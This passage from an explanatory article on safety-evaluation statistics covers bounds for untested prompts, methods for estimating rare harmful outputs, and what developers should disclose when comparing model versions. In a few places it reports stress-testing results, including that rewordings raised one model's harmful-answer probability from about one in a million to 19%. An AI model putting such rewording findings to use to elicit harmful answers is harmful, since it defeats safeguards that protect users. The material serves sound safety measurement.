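If the developer tested only high-score prompts, every other prompt had an inclusion probability of zero and no weights can represent it. The developer can still calculate limits from the formula introduced earlier:

Δ(target) = π × Δ(screened) + (1 − π) × Δ(rest)

In the pool of 100,000, π is 1% and Δ(screened) is −10 points. Δ(rest) could in principle be anything from −100 to +100 points. This range narrows if we assume that neither version fails on more than a certain share of the low-score prompts.

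| Assumed maximum failure rate on low-score prompts | Possible overall difference (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −99.1 to +98.9 |
| 1% | −1.09 to +0.89 |
| 0.1% | −0.199 to −0.001 |

Only the last assumption is strong enough to show that the newer version is safer, but it is false in this pool because the newer version fails on 0.3% of low-score prompts.

Instead of assuming a maximum, the developer can report the break-even point, the value of Δ(rest) that would cancel the gain:

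Δ(rest) = −Δ(screened) × π / (1 − π) = 10 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.101 points

The newer version is safer overall only if it adds fewer than about one failure per 1,000 low-score prompts. A test confined to harmful-looking prompts may be unable to rule out such a small increase.

The break-even point also shows how large a follow-up test should be. Suppose the developer knows from monitoring that the older version fails on 0.1% of low-score prompts. To be an improvement overall, the newer version then has to fail on less than about 0.2% of them. If it answers 1,490 random low-score prompts without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below that limit. In this pool, the newer version would have about a 99% chance of failing at least once, and the developer would then have reason not to claim an improvement.

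### Estimating very rare failures

Sampling below the threshold becomes impractical when failures are so rare that even a large random sample will probably contain none. Several methods can estimate such low failure rates with fewer answers.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, adapted the weighting idea to inputs. Their main method, importance sampling, oversamples inputs that are likely to trigger the rare output and weights the results to correct for this. If an input has natural probability p(x) but is sampled with probability q(x), each rare output it triggers counts as p(x)/q(x) of an occurrence. For an input drawn 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, that weight is one-thousandth. They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity.

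The researchers tried to estimate the probabilities of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and the other approach also beat ordinary sampling. But the models were tiny, and the "behaviour" was a single token (a word or piece of a word). The input distribution also had to be fully specified, with each token independent of the others, which isn't true of real prompts.

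Importance sampling also fails if the search finds no input that triggers the output, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities, and report that the search often finds nothing for the rarest outputs. In a comparison of versions, the one whose failures are harder to find could look safer than it is.

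*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. The researchers estimated the probability p that each prompt would produce a harmful output, took the ten highest values, and converted each to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

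Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds. If that ratio holds, −ln p is 6.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

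In tests on harmful chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it does not cover attackers who adapt their prompts. Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to show that a danger needs attention, but they are much too coarse to show that a newer version has halved the risk.

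*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model fails on a single prompt. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original was to produce it relative to the copy. If half of 500 answers are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, the estimated failure probability is 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%.

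The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out prompts whose ordinary answers contained no failures, so it does not test the rarest cases. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. It also relies on a grader and a copy that produces the same kinds of failure as the original.

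Angell and colleagues also found that sampling many answers per request can change which model looks safer. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, without jailbreaks. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each failed on 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request at ordinary temperature, Llama failed at least once on 74.0% and Qwen on 63.9%. A screen that drops prompts on which every model has been safe so far, like the one OpenAI used to filter StrongReject, could therefore discard real differences in rare failures.

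Small changes in wording mattered even more. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering one request harmfully, but the chance was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore poorly predict the risk when other people ask for the same thing. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst failure probability among unseen prompts fairly well, but they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests that had also been tested.

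Later methods are more precise but depend just as much on the choice of prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs, using a sampling scheme that learns where failures are common. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of severe behaviour, such as extremely long answers, with as few as 200 tests by multiplying the chances of reaching successively more extreme levels. They built artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, and caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. Using the same set of such prompts for both versions still allows a fair comparison on that set.

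### Matching the remedy to the bias

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from both versions | Luck in the recorded failures | The weak spots of the version used for screening |
| Threshold chosen on separate prompts | Luck in the choice of threshold | Any bias in the screen itself |
| Screening with a third model | The direct penalty on the older version | Failures that the third model shares more with one version |
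| Keeping either version's failures | One-sided selection | Bias when one version's failures are more concentrated |
| Weighted random sample from the whole pool | Bias from the choice of prompts within the pool | Grading errors, and any mismatch between the pool and the target distribution |
| Bounds | Unjustified certainty about untested prompts | A range that may be too wide to use |
| Rare-failure methods | The need for millions of ordinary answers | Dependence on the chosen prompts and on finding the failures |

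The first four remedies provide no evidence about prompts that the screen excluded. For a claim about ordinary use, it is usually best to take a random sample of recent traffic, as deployment simulation does, then draw a weighted sample from it and collect fresh answers.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't tell which of these biases apply unless the developer describes how it chose the prompts. For the pool of 100,000, a short description could be enough.

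| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 100,000 conversations drawn at random from May's traffic |
| Screen | A classifier's rating of the last user message |
| Models used in screening | The classifier's version, and any models whose answers supplied its training labels |
| Threshold | 0.7, which 1,000 prompts reached |
| Date fixed | 3 June, before either version answered any of the prompts |
| Inclusion probabilities | 1/2 at or above the threshold, 1/10 below it |
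| Older version's fresh failure rates | 20% at or above the threshold (100 of 500), 0.10% below it (10 of 9,900) |
| Newer version's fresh failure rates | 10% at or above the threshold (50 of 500), 0.30% below it (30 of 9,900) |

A reader could use these entries to recalculate the estimates of 300 and 400 and their uncertainty, or to apply different weights for a different mix of prompts. The date shows that the threshold was not chosen to suit the results. The list of screening models shows whether either version, or a close relative of one, was used to pick the prompts.

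Some developers already publish parts of this list. For JMedEthicBench, Liu and colleagues list which model from each family filtered the questions and which models took the test, and mark the one model that did both. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use and from human testers trying to provoke failures. To judge how far the improvement extends, a reader would also need to know whether Sol's failures helped determine which requests counted as challenging, and how both models did on requests that didn't.

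*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recommends that anyone building a benchmark to support real decisions start with a list of ways it could mislead. Selecting prompts because one version failed them belongs on that list. A developer can publish every item in the table above without releasing any prompts, which lets it protect its users' privacy and keep the test out of future training data.
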